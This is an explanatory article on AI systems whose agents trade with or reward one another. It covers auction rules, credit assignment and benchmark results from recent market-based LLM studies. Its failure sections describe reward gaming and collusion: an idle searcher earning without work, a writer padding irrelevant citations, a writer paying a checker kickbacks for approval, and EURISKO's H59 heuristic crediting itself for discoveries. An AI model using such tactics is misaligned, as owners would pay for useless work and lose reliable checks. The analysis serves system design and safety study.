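# Collusion and proxy gaming in AI systems whose parts trade with or reward one another

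## What an internal market of AI agents is

An internal market is an arrangement in which the parts of one AI system pay each other for work, for resources or for the right to act. Researchers usually call the parts agents. An agent can be a simple rule, a small neural network, or a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) working from its own set of instructions. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, use the term "market-based agent" for the whole system, since from the outside it behaves as one thing: it takes in a situation and produces an action, and trade among its sub-agents settles which action that is. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.)

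The money in such a market is normally just a balance that the program keeps for each agent, adding to it when the agent earns and subtracting from it when the agent pays. Designers want these balances to steer work towards the agents that do it well, and to record which agents helped. The system's owner is the person or organisation whose purpose it should serve. A balance measures only indirectly how well an agent serves that purpose, and an agent can sometimes add to its balance without helping the owner.

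### Why let the parts trade

In most systems that combine several large language models (LLMs), a central controller called an orchestrator decides which part acts next, and there is no market. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant design. It points out that the controller must plan the whole sequence of operations and work out how much each part contributed to the result, a task known as credit assignment.

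The case against central planning comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people, so no planner has all of it. *Markets and Computation*, by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler (1988), applied the argument to software. Knowledge of which computation deserves more memory or processor time is spread across thousands of programmers and the programs they write, and no fixed rule in an operating system can contain it. With prices, each program only needs to check whether its product sells for more than its inputs cost, because the input prices already reflect demand for those inputs from the rest of the system.

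Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, make the same case for language models. They argue that routing all information and every decision through an orchestrator slows the system down and creates a single point of failure, and that the orchestrator's burden grows with the number of agents. But the work grows with the number of agents in their own market too, because every agent consults the language model at every step to find out whether it is eligible to bid.

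A more serious problem is that language models may not meet Hayek's premise, which requires each part to have information about its own costs and chances of success that the centre lacks. *MarketBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as market participants, found that current agents have too little information about what they can do and at what cost. Giving a model a short summary of its own past performance helped, but left it far from the theoretical best. Gemp and colleagues consider off-the-shelf models so unreliable in this respect that they train a small separate network to bid for each model instead of letting it set its own prices.

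Another argument for markets concerns credit assignment, and it does not depend on self-knowledge in quite the same way. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on an online forum, defines the problem as turning feedback into improvements in a strategy with many interacting pieces. When a system of twenty parts produces a wrong answer, the owner learns that something failed but not what. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) compares the usual way of training a single model to a command economy, because one central objective assigns all the reward and blame. In a market, an agent's share of the credit depends on what later agents will pay for what it produced. Nobody has to calculate the shares, provided that the later agents' bids are good estimates of what the product is worth.

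### A searcher, a writer and a checker

A system might answer questions with three kinds of agent. A searcher finds documents, a writer drafts an answer from them, and a checker corrects the draft and submits it. The owner compares the submitted answer with one already known to be right and pays 10 if they match. That 10 is the outside reward, the payment that enters the internal market from the owner or the task rather than from another agent.

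The agents buy and sell the right to work on the question in its current state, first alone, then with documents attached, then with a draft. At each step, the agents that can work on it in that state bid, and the highest bidder acts. Under a payment rule called the bucket brigade, each acting agent pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The searcher acts first, so it pays an account of the owner's, which Qi and colleagues call the house. Suppose that several agents of each kind compete and that the winning bids are 2, 5 and 8.

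| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 2 to the house | 5 from the writer | 3 |
| Writer | 5 to the searcher | 8 from the checker | 3 |
| Checker | 8 to the writer | 10 from the owner | 2 |

The bids rise along the chain because a question with a draft attached is closer to the 10 than a bare question is.

Money enters this market through the outside reward and whenever the owner adds a new agent, which needs a starting balance to bid. It leaves through the house, which takes 2 here, and through the cost of running the language model. If each action cost its agent 1, the three agents would keep a total of 5 instead of 8. Qi and colleagues also charge every agent a periodic rent. Their system deletes agents whose balance falls below zero and makes slightly altered copies of rich ones.

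The searcher receives exactly what the writer pays. This rule, that one agent receives whatever another pays, is called conservation of money, and it means no agent can create money. Some auctions break it. If a rival writer had bid 4, a second-price auction would charge the winning writer only 4. In one version that Gemp and colleagues study, the searcher would still receive the full 5, and the marketplace would have to supply the missing 1. Economists also use a stricter condition, budget balance, under which payments to agents add up to exactly the value available, with no outside subsidy or surplus. The payments in the table don't meet this condition, because the three agents end up with 8 of the 10 and the house keeps the other 2.

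*Markets and Computation* considers the case in which one user owns everything in the system. The currency then merely circulates, which uses some computation, and "one hopes" it yields information that helps coordinate the work. That information is all the owner gets from the payments. When money goes to the wrong agent, the owner gets wrong answers, wasted computation and, where wealth determines which agents survive, a growing number of copies of a useless agent.

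### Where the idea came from

In 1985 the computer scientist John Holland published the bucket brigade, an algorithm for programs made of many small rules that bid against one another to act. Jürgen Schmidhuber's learning systems of 1987 enforced conservation of money, which Holland's scheme had not, and in 1989 he applied the idea to a neural network, with connection strengths as the currency. *Markets and Computation* proposed trade as a way to organise computing in general, in systems it called "agoric", from the Greek word for a marketplace. Its companion essay, *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), compared markets with biological ecosystems and with EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering new rules of thumb. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) introduced the Hayek Machine, a market of simple agents that learned to solve block-stacking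 puzzles as prices came to estimate future reward. None of this work proved that the agents' bidding would serve the system as a whole. Chang and colleagues proved this in 2020 under restrictive conditions, and in 2026 Qi and colleagues and Gemp and colleagues used language models as the traders.

### Three ways to fail the owner

The searcher in the table could also win its auction, open no documents and pass on the bare question. The writer's bid is fixed at 5, so it still pays 5, then answers from what its language model already contains. If the answer happens to be right, the owner pays 10, and the searcher has earned 3 without producing anything. It can do this without a false score or an accomplice because the payment rule doesn't detect empty contributions. According to *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Holland's bucket brigade was open to similar "parasites", which grew rich by triggering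 useful rules while adding nothing themselves.

Proxy gaming, unlike collusion, needs only one agent. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants, such as a score, a price or an agent's wealth. An agent games a proxy by raising it while what the owner wants stays the same or declines. Suppose the owner has no list of right answers and pays 10 for any answer with at least three citations, on the theory that well-supported answers tend to be true. The writer attaches three citations to pages that have nothing to do with the question. The owner pays because the writer, unlike the idle searcher, has produced exactly what the owner measured, and drafts of this kind keep their price.

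Collusion requires at least two agents. Suppose the owner makes the checker a judge, pays it a flat 2 for each verdict, and pays the writer 8 whenever the verdict is favourable. The writer turns in a bad draft and offers the checker 3 of the 8 for approving it. If the checker accepts, each of them ends up with 5, and the owner has paid 10 for a bad draft. The writer needs the checker because it cannot approve its own draft, and the checker, on a flat fee, gains nothing by approving bad work unless someone pays it to. A kickback is a payment like this one, which a judged agent makes to its judge out of the reward the judge granted.

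*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines AI collusion as "the problem of unwanted cooperation between AI systems". Hammond and colleagues distinguish it from miscoordination and conflict, in which agents fail to cooperate when cooperation is wanted. The definition is deliberately broad. Collusion ordinarily implies secrecy and often illegality, but they observe that it may be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading program, and that existing law may not cover what such programs do. They also doubt that the usual distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they do not, will hold for machines that can exchange information in unfamiliar ways.

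In an internal market, collusion means cooperation between agents that benefits them at the owner's expense, whether they agree on it openly or reach it without communicating. Two rival writers are colluding if each has learned that a higher bid only provokes a higher bid from the other, and both have settled at 1 where they used to offer 5. The searcher can then no longer cover its costs, and the owner's questions go without documents. But a low price does not prove collusion. A system's only writer can do the same damage by offering 1, without cooperating with anyone, because the searcher has nobody else to sell to. This is a monopsony, a market with only one buyer, who can therefore pay almost nothing.

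Collusion and proxy gaming can occur together. A writer that bribes a checker is colluding with it, and is also gaming a proxy, because the checker's verdict stands in for quality. The distinction still matters when fixing such a system, because a better measure of quality would stop writers from padding their citations but would not make two colluding writers compete again.

### Markets inside a system and markets between firms

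Most of the evidence on collusion between algorithms comes from programs that set prices for rival firms. Hammond and colleagues describe the German petrol market, where stations widely adopted adaptive pricing programs from 2017. Margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets generally, which they take as a strong sign that the programs had adapted to collude. *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a study of language models in simulated marketplaces, cites Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which leading models ran competing businesses and some formed what amounted to price cartels. But collusion does not always happen, even between firms. In *Agent Bazaar*'s own simulations, sellers undercut one another until they were selling below cost.

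In those markets customers pay for the collusion and the firms that own the programs profit from it, so the firms have little reason to stop it. In an internal market one party owns every trader and bears the loss. That owner can also read every balance, rewrite the auction overnight and delete an agent, which no competition authority can do. *Markets and Computation* argues that a human legal system can only punish violations after the fact, whereas a computer system can make some of them impossible. The petrol stations show that pricing programs can probably learn to collude, but they are a poor guide to how long collusion would last under an owner who wants to end it.

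### Traders or subroutines

Idle searchers and kickbacks arise only when agents have something to gain. A self-interested agent is a part that training, selection or instruction pushes to increase its own payoff. A subroutine does a specified job when called and has no payoff of its own. The owner of the question-answering system could replace the bids and balances with a short program that calls the search, then the drafting, then the checking. But then somebody would have to specify each job, set the order, and find the faulty part when answers go wrong, which is the work the market was supposed to take over.

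Miller and Drexler were enthusiastic about these markets but treated them as a practical matter. They wrote in *Markets and Computation* that simple programs have no claim to freedom, and that trusting them with decisions makes sense only if prices lead them to decisions that serve the general interest. Because every transaction requires accounting and negotiation, they predicted that small parts would cluster into "firms" run by direct instruction, with trade only between the clusters.

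Agents can also become self-interested through either training or selection. Gemp and colleagues explicitly train each bidding network to increase its profit. In the market of Qi and colleagues, an agent receives a fixed bid when it enters and makes no later decisions about money, so on its own it looks much like a subroutine. But the system copies rich agents and deletes bankrupt ones, which over many rounds favours whatever behaviour makes an agent rich, whether or not it is useful. Deleting every mention of profit from the agents' instructions would not change this, as long as their balances decide which of them survive.

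## How payments pass credit back through a chain of agents

Copying rich agents helps the owner only if the useful agents are the ones that get rich. Under the bucket brigade, the owner pays only the agent that finishes the task, so which agents get rich depends on the prices that agents pay one another.

### Holland's middlemen

Holland (1985) designed the bucket brigade for programs made of if-then rules. Each rule has a number called its strength, which serves as its balance. A rule whose condition holds bids a small fraction of its strength, such as an eighth, for the right to act. The winner pays its bid out of its strength, in equal shares, to the rules whose earlier messages satisfied its condition. Holland called each rule a "middleman" because it buys from suppliers and sells to customers.

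Credit moves back slowly under this payment scheme. For example, a chain might have three rules that all start with a strength of zero and each bid a quarter of their strength, with the last rule receiving 10 whenever the chain finishes. In the first round, only the last rule earns anything, and its strength rises to 10. In the second round, it bids 2.5, which goes to the middle rule. In the third round, the middle rule bids a quarter of that 2.5, so the first rule receives about 0.6. A chain of twenty rules would need twenty rounds before its first rule earned anything. Strengths keep rising until each rule pays out as much as it takes in. In this chain, that happens when all three bids reach 10, which is the reward still to come.

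QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a programming lecture, rebuilds a 1990 experiment by the economists Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent that used the same kind of payments in a small trading economy. Each of three types of trader produces a good it doesn't want, and no two types each produce what the other wants. Some traders can therefore get the good they want only by accepting one they don't want and trading it on. A rule that makes such a trade earns no immediate reward. But the rule that later triggers consumption collects the reward and pays the trading rule before it, which in turn pays the rule before that, so after enough rounds the rules for these intermediate trades gain strength too. When all rules started with equal strength, the traders came to use the good with the lowest storage cost as money. The 1990 design changed one part of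 Holland's bookkeeping by recording each rule's average net income instead of a running total, and QuantEcon credits this change with making the strengths converge.

### One question, payment by payment

In the language-model market of Qi and colleagues, two lines of arithmetic update the balances after each auction. Write W for an agent's balance, b for the winning bid, and r for any outside reward that the winner collects:

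- acting agent: W becomes W − b + r
- previous agent: W becomes W + b

Suppose competition in the question-answering system has raised the bids from 2, 5 and 8 to 3, 6 and 8, and each agent starts with 20.

| Event | Searcher | Writer | Checker | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Searcher wins and pays 3 to the house | 17 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Writer wins and pays 6 to the searcher | 23 | 14 | 20 | 3 |
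| Checker wins and pays 8 to the writer | 23 | 22 | 12 | 3 |
| Owner pays the checker 10 for a right answer | 23 | 22 | 22 | 3 |

Not counting computing costs, the searcher has made 3, the writer 2 and the checker 2. The house holds the other 3 of the owner's 10.

A wrong answer would have left the checker with 12. The searcher and the writer would have kept their profits even if the fault was theirs, because the buyers had already paid them. Their mistakes reduce their income only later, when buyers offer less. Suppose that writers become careless and only half of the submitted answers are right. A checker then collects 5 per question on average, so one that keeps paying 8 loses an average of 3 per question and eventually goes bankrupt. Checkers that bid less than 5 replace it, and writers that still pay 6 for documents then lose money too. The price of documents may also fall, although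 the searcher did nothing wrong, because good documents are worth less when all the writers are careless.

### Why a price can estimate future reward

A draft has no value of its own to the checker, who buys it for what the owner is likely to pay later. Reinforcement learning has a standard way of calculating this kind of value, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It avoids following every possible future to its end. The value of a situation is the immediate reward for the best available action, plus the value of the situation that the action leads to:

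V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · V(s′) ]

Here s is the current situation, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in it, and s′ is the situation that follows. If s′ depends on chance, its value is averaged over the possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a three-step task it can be left at 1.

The calculation runs backwards from the end. Suppose a checker working on a usable draft submits a right answer 90% of the time. A question with a usable draft is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If a writer turns useful documents into a usable draft 80% of the time, a question with useful documents is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If a searcher finds useful documents 75% of the time, the bare question is worth 0.75 × 7.2 = 5.4.

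An agent in the market does the same calculation with a price in place of V(s′). The writer needs to know only that checkers pay 8 for a usable draft, not how often checkers succeed or what the owner pays. The right to work on the documents is therefore worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to the writer, which bids 6 and expects to make 0.4. The searcher sees that writers pay 6, values the bare question at 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, and bids 3.

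These prices fall short of the Bellman values by 1 for the draft, 1.2 for the documents and 2.4 for the bare question. Each agent keeps a margin, which lowers the price paid to the agents before it. In a longer chain, the margins could add up until the payment for an early step no longer covers its cost, even though the step is well worth taking. The bucket brigade reproduces Bellman's sum if the payment from the next winner equals, on average, the discounted value of continuing, a necessary condition that Qi and colleagues make explicit. The condition doesn't explain why any agent would bid that much.

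### An auction that rewards honest bids

An agent's Q-value is the expected total reward if that agent acts now and the best agents act from then on. If every agent bid its Q-value, the highest bidder would always be the right one to act. Baum noticed this in the 1990s, and Chang and colleagues later stated it as a formal proposition. But an agent that pays its own bid gains nothing by bidding its full Q-value, so it will bid less, which economists call shading.

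Chang and colleagues used a Vickrey auction, also called a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose documents are worth 6.4 to one writer and its rival bids 4. If the first writer bids 6.4, it wins and pays 4. A bid of 5 would also win at a price of 4, while a bid of 3 would lose a profitable job. Bidding 9 instead of 6.4 changes the outcome only when the rival bids between 6.4 and 9, and then the writer wins but pays more than the job is worth. So the writer can do no better than bid its true value, whatever the rival does.

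This argument covers a single auction, but in a chain the value of winning depends on what later agents bid. Chang and colleagues therefore defined an agent's profit as the outside reward it collects, plus the discounted highest bid at the next step, minus the second-highest bid at its own step. They proved that every agent bidding its Q-value is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs. The result is stronger for tasks with a fixed number of steps. At the last step only the reward matters, so each agent does best to bid the reward's true value. Agents at the step before can take those bids as given, so bidding the true value is best for them too, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step. Other equilibria may exist, but they rely on bids that are never better than the true value and sometimes worse.

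The proof holds only if bidders are short-sighted, meaning that each agent maximises its profit on the current sale and ignores how its bid affects later ones. An agent that looked further ahead might overpay for a while to bankrupt a rival, and the argument for honest bids would no longer apply. Chang and colleagues note that if sales could not be treated separately, one would have to analyse the whole system as a repeated game, which is much harder. An owner who trains small bidding networks can make them short-sighted by rewarding each one only for the current transaction, as Chang and colleagues did. This would be harder with a language model that sets its own bids and can plan.

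Every agent must also have an exact copy bidding against it. Without copies, a second-price auction charges the buyer less than its bid, but under the definition above the seller receives the full bid. A buyer could then bid far more than a job is worth without paying more, and agents earlier in the chain would treat the inflated bid as real value. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. An exact copy has the same Q-value and so makes the same bid. The two highest bids are then equal, so the buyer pays what the seller receives.

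Copies also make agents less likely to get stuck in a bad equilibrium while learning. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. Neither has a reason to change, because the first wins and pays nothing, while the second could win only by paying 100 for something worth 2. The worse agent therefore acts every time. If the first agent has a copy that also bids about 100, the winner pays about 100 for something worth 1 and soon learns to bid less. The theorem establishes only that the good equilibrium exists, so experiments are needed to test whether learning agents find it.

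### Who pays, who receives and who makes up the difference

The auction rules differ most when the top two bids are far apart. Suppose two checkers bid 8 and 5 for the same draft.

| Rule | Winning checker pays | Writer receives | Marketplace adds | With only one checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price (bucket brigade) | 8 | 8 | 0 | The checker lowers its bid towards 0, and the writer gets almost nothing |
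| Second-price (Vickrey) | 5 | 8 | 3 | The checker pays 0, and the marketplace pays its whole bid to the writer |
| Credit-conserving second-price | 5 | 5 | 0 | The checker pays 0, and the writer gets 0 |

If the copies were exact, the two bids would be equal and all the rows would show the same payments. But the copies' bids vary, because each bidding network in Chang and colleagues' system draws its bid at random from a range it has learned. They therefore compared the rules on a task called Chain, in which agents move one step left or right along a line of six positions and earn 0.8 only if they reach the right-hand end within 20 steps.

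Without copies, the first-price and credit-conserving agents learned to bid close to zero, and the systems failed to find the best policy. The first-price bidders had no close rival, so each paid as little as it could. Under the credit-conserving rule, each seller received only the second-highest bid, so the value shrank at each step back from the goal. The plain second-price agents bid close to the correct values, but the agent that moves left sometimes outbid the one that moves right, even with copies. With copies, the credit-conserving rule produced bids closest to the true values and learned fastest.

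A second task shows how that rule can fail without copies. The task amounts to a short corridor with a pit at the left and a wall at the right. One agent steps left and the other steps right. From the right-hand position, stepping left earns 0.5, and stepping into the wall earns 0.3 and changes nothing. From the left-hand position, stepping right earns 0.5 and stepping left leads to endless losses. The best policy is to go back and forth, for 0.5 a step. But when the left-stepper sells the left-hand position, it receives only the second-highest bid, which is its own bid of 0, since it would fall into the pit if it won. It therefore values its move from the right-hand position at 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. The right-stepper, by staying at the wall, can sell the right-hand position back to itself at the left-stepper's bid of 0.5, so it values its own move at 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and wins every auction. Both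 agents bid what their moves are worth to them, but the system earns only 0.3 a step. When Chang and colleagues added copies, the price of the left-hand position rose to its real value, and the agents learned a better policy.

First-price auctions avoid both the subsidy and the lost value, but they lead bidders to shade their bids, offering less than the item is worth to them. If the better writer values the documents at 6.4 and bids 4, a weaker writer that values them at 5 can win with 4.5. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies how much value a market can lose this way. The price of anarchy is the worst-case ratio between the value strategic bidders achieve and the best possible value. For a first-price auction of a single item, the known bound is 1 − 1/e, so strategic bidders always achieve at least about 63 per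 cent of the best value. If the bidders' values are independent, the bound rises to 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5 per cent.

Close competition improves the guarantee. Trivedi and colleagues prove that if at least two bidders always value the job at a fraction α or more of the expected top value, the guarantee rises to (1 − 1/e) + α/e, which is about 82 per cent when α is one half. But if two bidders reach 90 per cent of the expected top value only 90 per cent of the time, the guarantee falls back to 63 per cent. With four such bidders it is about 74 per cent, and with sixteen about 84 per cent. In simulations on a large set of prompts and models, actual losses were often much smaller than the worst case. These results concern one auction for one job and do not directly cover a chain in which every seller's income depends on how far the next buyer bids below its true value.

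### What happens when each step has one buyer

Gemp and colleagues object to exact copies because an agent bidding against its own copy pays exactly what the job is worth to it and makes no profit. A firm that owned the agent would have no reason to enter the market, nor would it copy the agent or let a competitor do so. This objection is strong for a market between firms. It matters less in an internal market, where the owner can copy any agent and the agents cannot decline to take part. But zero profit is still a problem there if the owner charges rent, as Qi and colleagues do, because an agent that only breaks even on its work will eventually go bankrupt.

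Gemp and colleagues built a simulated translation market to see how much competition a chain needs. Its agents translate between pairs of languages, each at its own cost, and a completed translation into the target language earns $1. Translating French to English directly costs 50 cents, while going through Spanish costs 2 cents. The cheapest route from French to Korean goes through Spanish and English and costs 4 cents. The agents must find these routes through their bids alone.

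With one agent for each pair of languages, many steps had a single buyer. In the second-price auction, that buyer bid honestly and paid nothing, so the marketplace had to pay the seller. At the Spanish step this came to 88 cents, most of the final reward. In the other auctions, the chain collapsed because the lone buyer paid almost nothing, and the seller couldn't cover its computing costs and went bankrupt. This sometimes left an earlier step with a single buyer too, and the bankruptcies spread back towards the start of the chain.

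This danger depends on how many agents can profitably take the next step on a particular task, so an owner who just counts agents could miss it. In this market, German had two possible buyers, but for any given task only one of them led towards the target language, so the other had no reason to bid.

Gemp and colleagues then added competitors whose costs were up to 50% above or below those of the originals. Prices rose, income reached the early steps again, and the agents found the 4-cent route without a subsidy. With two competitors per step, success depended on how the agents learned to bid. Each agent estimates what a job is worth and multiplies the estimate by a shading factor below 1. Mirror descent, which lowers the factor after a win and raises it after a loss, kept the chain working, as did PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Two methods that use a statistical model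 of the winning bid did poorly. One of them, Thompson sampling, bids a random amount near its best estimate of the bid needed to win, so it loses half its auctions even when the estimate is exactly right. With four competitors per step, all the methods succeeded.

### The market against a central controller

In the same study, Gemp and colleagues tested first-price markets of language models on three kinds of task. For the News Market, they generated 1,000 fictional corporate scandals and divided the documents about each among four sources: an encyclopedia, medical journals, news reports and social media. Because the scandals are fictional, no model can answer from memory. Two agents with different search styles compete to sell material from each source, and a sales agent writes the final answer. The baseline is ReAct, a method in which a single model alternates between reasoning and calling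 tools.

| Task and system | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| News Market: ReAct, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
| News Market: ReAct, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060 cents |
| News Market: small-model market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| News Market: small-model market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 cents |
| HotpotQA: ReAct, small model | 84.8% | 0.042 cents |
| HotpotQA: ReAct, larger model | 91.2% | 1.677 cents |
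| HotpotQA: small-model market, mirror descent | 85.0% | 0.344 cents |

The best News Market result comes close to the larger model at a tenth of the cost, but it depends heavily on the bidding method. Switching from mirror descent to PPO lowers the score by 33 percentage points and leaves the market worse than a single small model. Gemp and colleagues explain that PPO compares each profit with the recent average. As competition narrows the margins, even a winning bid brings a below-average profit, so the agents learn to bid too low. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs, the market only matched the single small model and cost eight times as much.

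Most of that cost went on an assessor, a central language model that rates from 0 to 10 how useful each agent would be at the current step. The agents' bids depend on these ratings. In the News Market, the assessor's instructions require a score of 0 or 1 for the sales agent while facts are missing, and 8 to 10 for the sources holding those facts, so that the sources win. The assessor therefore does a large part of what an orchestrator does. The agents still learn what each rating is worth in money, but the News Market result is weak evidence that prices alone can determine the order of the steps. The market also had the advantage of learning from earlier tasks of the same kind, while the ReAct model worked from fixed instructions.

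The third test used olympiad-level mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection. Generators bid to propose a solution, verifiers bid to check it, and refiners bid to improve it. A submitter bids against the verifiers and refiners, and the work ends when it wins, so the system runs another round only if some agent values the extra work above submitting the current answer. On problems kept out of training, the market solved 74.8 per cent with an average of 0.28 refinements per problem. A central controller instructed to decide when to refine solved 72.6 per cent with an average of 0.24. A single attempt with no refinement solved 69.2 per cent, and an attempt with two compulsory refinements solved 71.8 per cent. The market's lead of about two points over the controller is statistically significant, but training may account for some of it, since the market's value estimates were trained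 and the controller was only prompted.

Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work. All the recoveries they report depend on rivals competing, so bidders that agreed to keep prices low could bring back the conditions of a single buyer.

### Letting bankruptcy set the prices

In the market of Qi and colleagues, the system sets each agent's fixed bid slightly above the highest rival bid when the agent first becomes eligible to act, so the agent wins its first auction and the system tests its work at least once. An agent that bids more than its work is worth eventually goes bankrupt. If an agent bids less, it grows rich, and altered copies of it enter with slightly higher bids and take over its work, until the next entrant would make a loss.

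Qi and colleagues prove that under this process the highest surviving bid ends up below the value of the best agent available, by no more than the small premium that newcomers add. The proof assumes that the same kind of situation keeps recurring, that suitable newcomers keep appearing, and that what an agent can earn in a situation doesn't drift over time. The last assumption is doubtful in a working market, because a searcher's earnings depend on the writers' bids and the market keeps replacing writers. Qi and colleagues call the approximation coarse. In their tests, fixed bids worked better than bids chosen by a language model, a single bid for everyone, or bids proportional to wealth as in Holland's scheme.

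If an agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the system deletes it, restores the other agents' balances and runs the task again. New agents are either variations on the richest agent, which the study calls exploitation, or revisions of failed ones, which it calls exploration. In both cases a language model rewrites the agent's instructions, but the agent's underlying model stays the same. At test time the payments stop, and the frozen bids only determine which agent acts.

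The experiments cover five tasks. MATH is a set of competition problems, and each agent could write only short passages. Finance-Agent-Bench contains questions about company filings, and each agent had one of four tools. FrontierScience-Research consists of open-ended scientific questions. The accelerator task is to arrange computations on a chip to minimise the product of energy and delay. Cloudcast is to write a program that moves data between cloud providers cheaply. Lower figures are better on the last two tasks.

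| Task | Market, mean | Market, best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Finance-Agent-Bench | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, one agent with all tools; 50.0%, debating agents |
| FrontierScience-Research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean and 5.0% best, self-improving agents |
| Accelerator design | 39.3, over 24 chip workloads | not given | 43.1, one unrestricted agent; 80.2, specialised non-LLM method |
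| Cloudcast | 673 | 657 | 930, evolutionary coding agent |

On MATH, the market beats an unrestricted agent in its best run but not on average. Qi and colleagues headline the rise from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent and say that the market beats the unrestricted agent, but their comparison of settings lists 57.0 as the best run and 43.9 as the mean, eight points below that agent. On the financial questions the market leads on average, but the test has only 20 questions, so its 2.5-point lead over the debating agents amounts to half a question. The best result on the scientific questions is four right out of 20. For Cloudcast, Qi and colleagues describe 673 as the average of three attempts in one passage and as the best cost in another. Either way it is well below 930, and the market reached it in 30 rounds, compared with 300 for the coding agent.

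Qi and colleagues removed parts of the economy one at a time on the financial task to see which mattered. Without exploration, the mean fell from 52.5 to 26.0 per cent and the best run from 65.0 to 40.0. Without exploitation, the mean fell to 33.5, but the best run still reached 60.0. Without auctions, the mean was 48.0 and the best run 58.5, a small loss on a test of this size. Replacing and revising agents seems to have contributed more than bidding for the right to act. On MATH, raising the rent tenfold, cutting rewards to a fifth and quadrupling rewards each lowered the mean from 43.9 to between 39.0 and 41.8, and the best run from 57.0 to between 44.0 and 47.0.

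The scientific task gives some idea of what this selection rewards. The market succeeded on 11 of 40 training questions, and descendants of a single derivation agent took part in nine of those successes. The instructions in this lineage grew from four general points to eight specific checks, such as counting equations against unknowns and substituting a result back into the original equations. Separate verifiers did much of this checking at first, but the market used them less as the derivation agents learned to check their own work.

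If combining jobs is profitable, one agent that can do everything might take over the market. Qi and colleagues tested this on the financial task by adding a generalist with access to all four tools. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while some of the specialist groups grew to between five and eight. They suggest that the generalist's instructions filled up with broad advice for many jobs, while each specialist's became more precise about one. The test covered one domain and 30 training tasks, so it is only modest evidence that specialists would remain competitive in a longer run or against a stronger model.

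## How agents earn money without doing useful work

### A heuristic that credited itself

The parts of Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO were heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to look for a fast way to compute any inverse function that the program would need even once. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, and a higher worth brought it more computing time. EURISKO had no prices or auctions, but its heuristics competed for worth, which worked much like wealth. Some heuristics worked on a subject such as set theory or chip design, while others wrote new heuristics, altered old ones and set their worth. Lenat had kept these judging rules fixed in an earlier program, AM, but he let them change in EURISKO so that the program could improve them.

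One of the first heuristics written by EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program, quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat couldn't see why, so he monitored the heuristic, labelled H59, and found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO treated a heuristic's discoveries as evidence of its worth, so H59 gained worth from conjectures it hadn't helped to find.

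Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally added a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify. In another case, EURISKO produced a heuristic saying that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, this heuristic was among the first that the program deleted, which solved the problem.

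Miller and Drexler point out a drawback of the protected layer. It stops parasites only if it contains every rule that assigns worth, since any such rule left outside can still change into one that rewards itself. But if all these rules are inside, a large part of the program can never improve on its original design or adapt to changes elsewhere in the system. Lenat would then have lost much of what he gained by moving from AM to EURISKO.

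### Why a ban on self-reward is not enough

Miller and Drexler trace the problem to EURISKO's heuristics being able to create worth from nothing. Worth was a claim on the computer's time, and H59 could increase its own worth without any other heuristic giving up worth. A rule against raising one's own worth would have stopped H59, but two heuristics could still have raised each other's. A heuristic could also pass some of its resources to a judge that already rated it highly, and so increase that judge's influence. Miller and Drexler expect such "conspiracies" to arise without any planning. If a random change to a heuristic makes it strengthen a judge that rates it highly, the heuristic gets better ratings and the program keeps it.

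Their remedy is to replace worth with a currency that heuristics cannot create, and to make each heuristic pay for its computing time and for the services of others. The reason this works is simple bookkeeping. Take any group of agents and, over some period, write:

- R for the outside reward that members of the group collect
- S for what members receive from agents outside the group
- P for what members pay to agents outside the group
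- C for what members pay for computing

When one member pays another, the payment lowers one balance and raises the other by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the group's total. The total therefore changes by

R + S − P − C

and the payments inside the group drop out, however many there are and however large.

Suppose three heuristics start with 20 units of money each. In every round, each pays 5 to the next one in a ring and 1 for computing. Each also receives 5, so its balance falls by 1 a round and reaches zero after twenty. The result would be the same if they paid each other 15 instead of 5. If one of them collected all the money, it would look rich for a while, but the three together would still lose 3 a round. In EURISKO, by contrast, three heuristics that rated one another could all have climbed towards the maximum rating.

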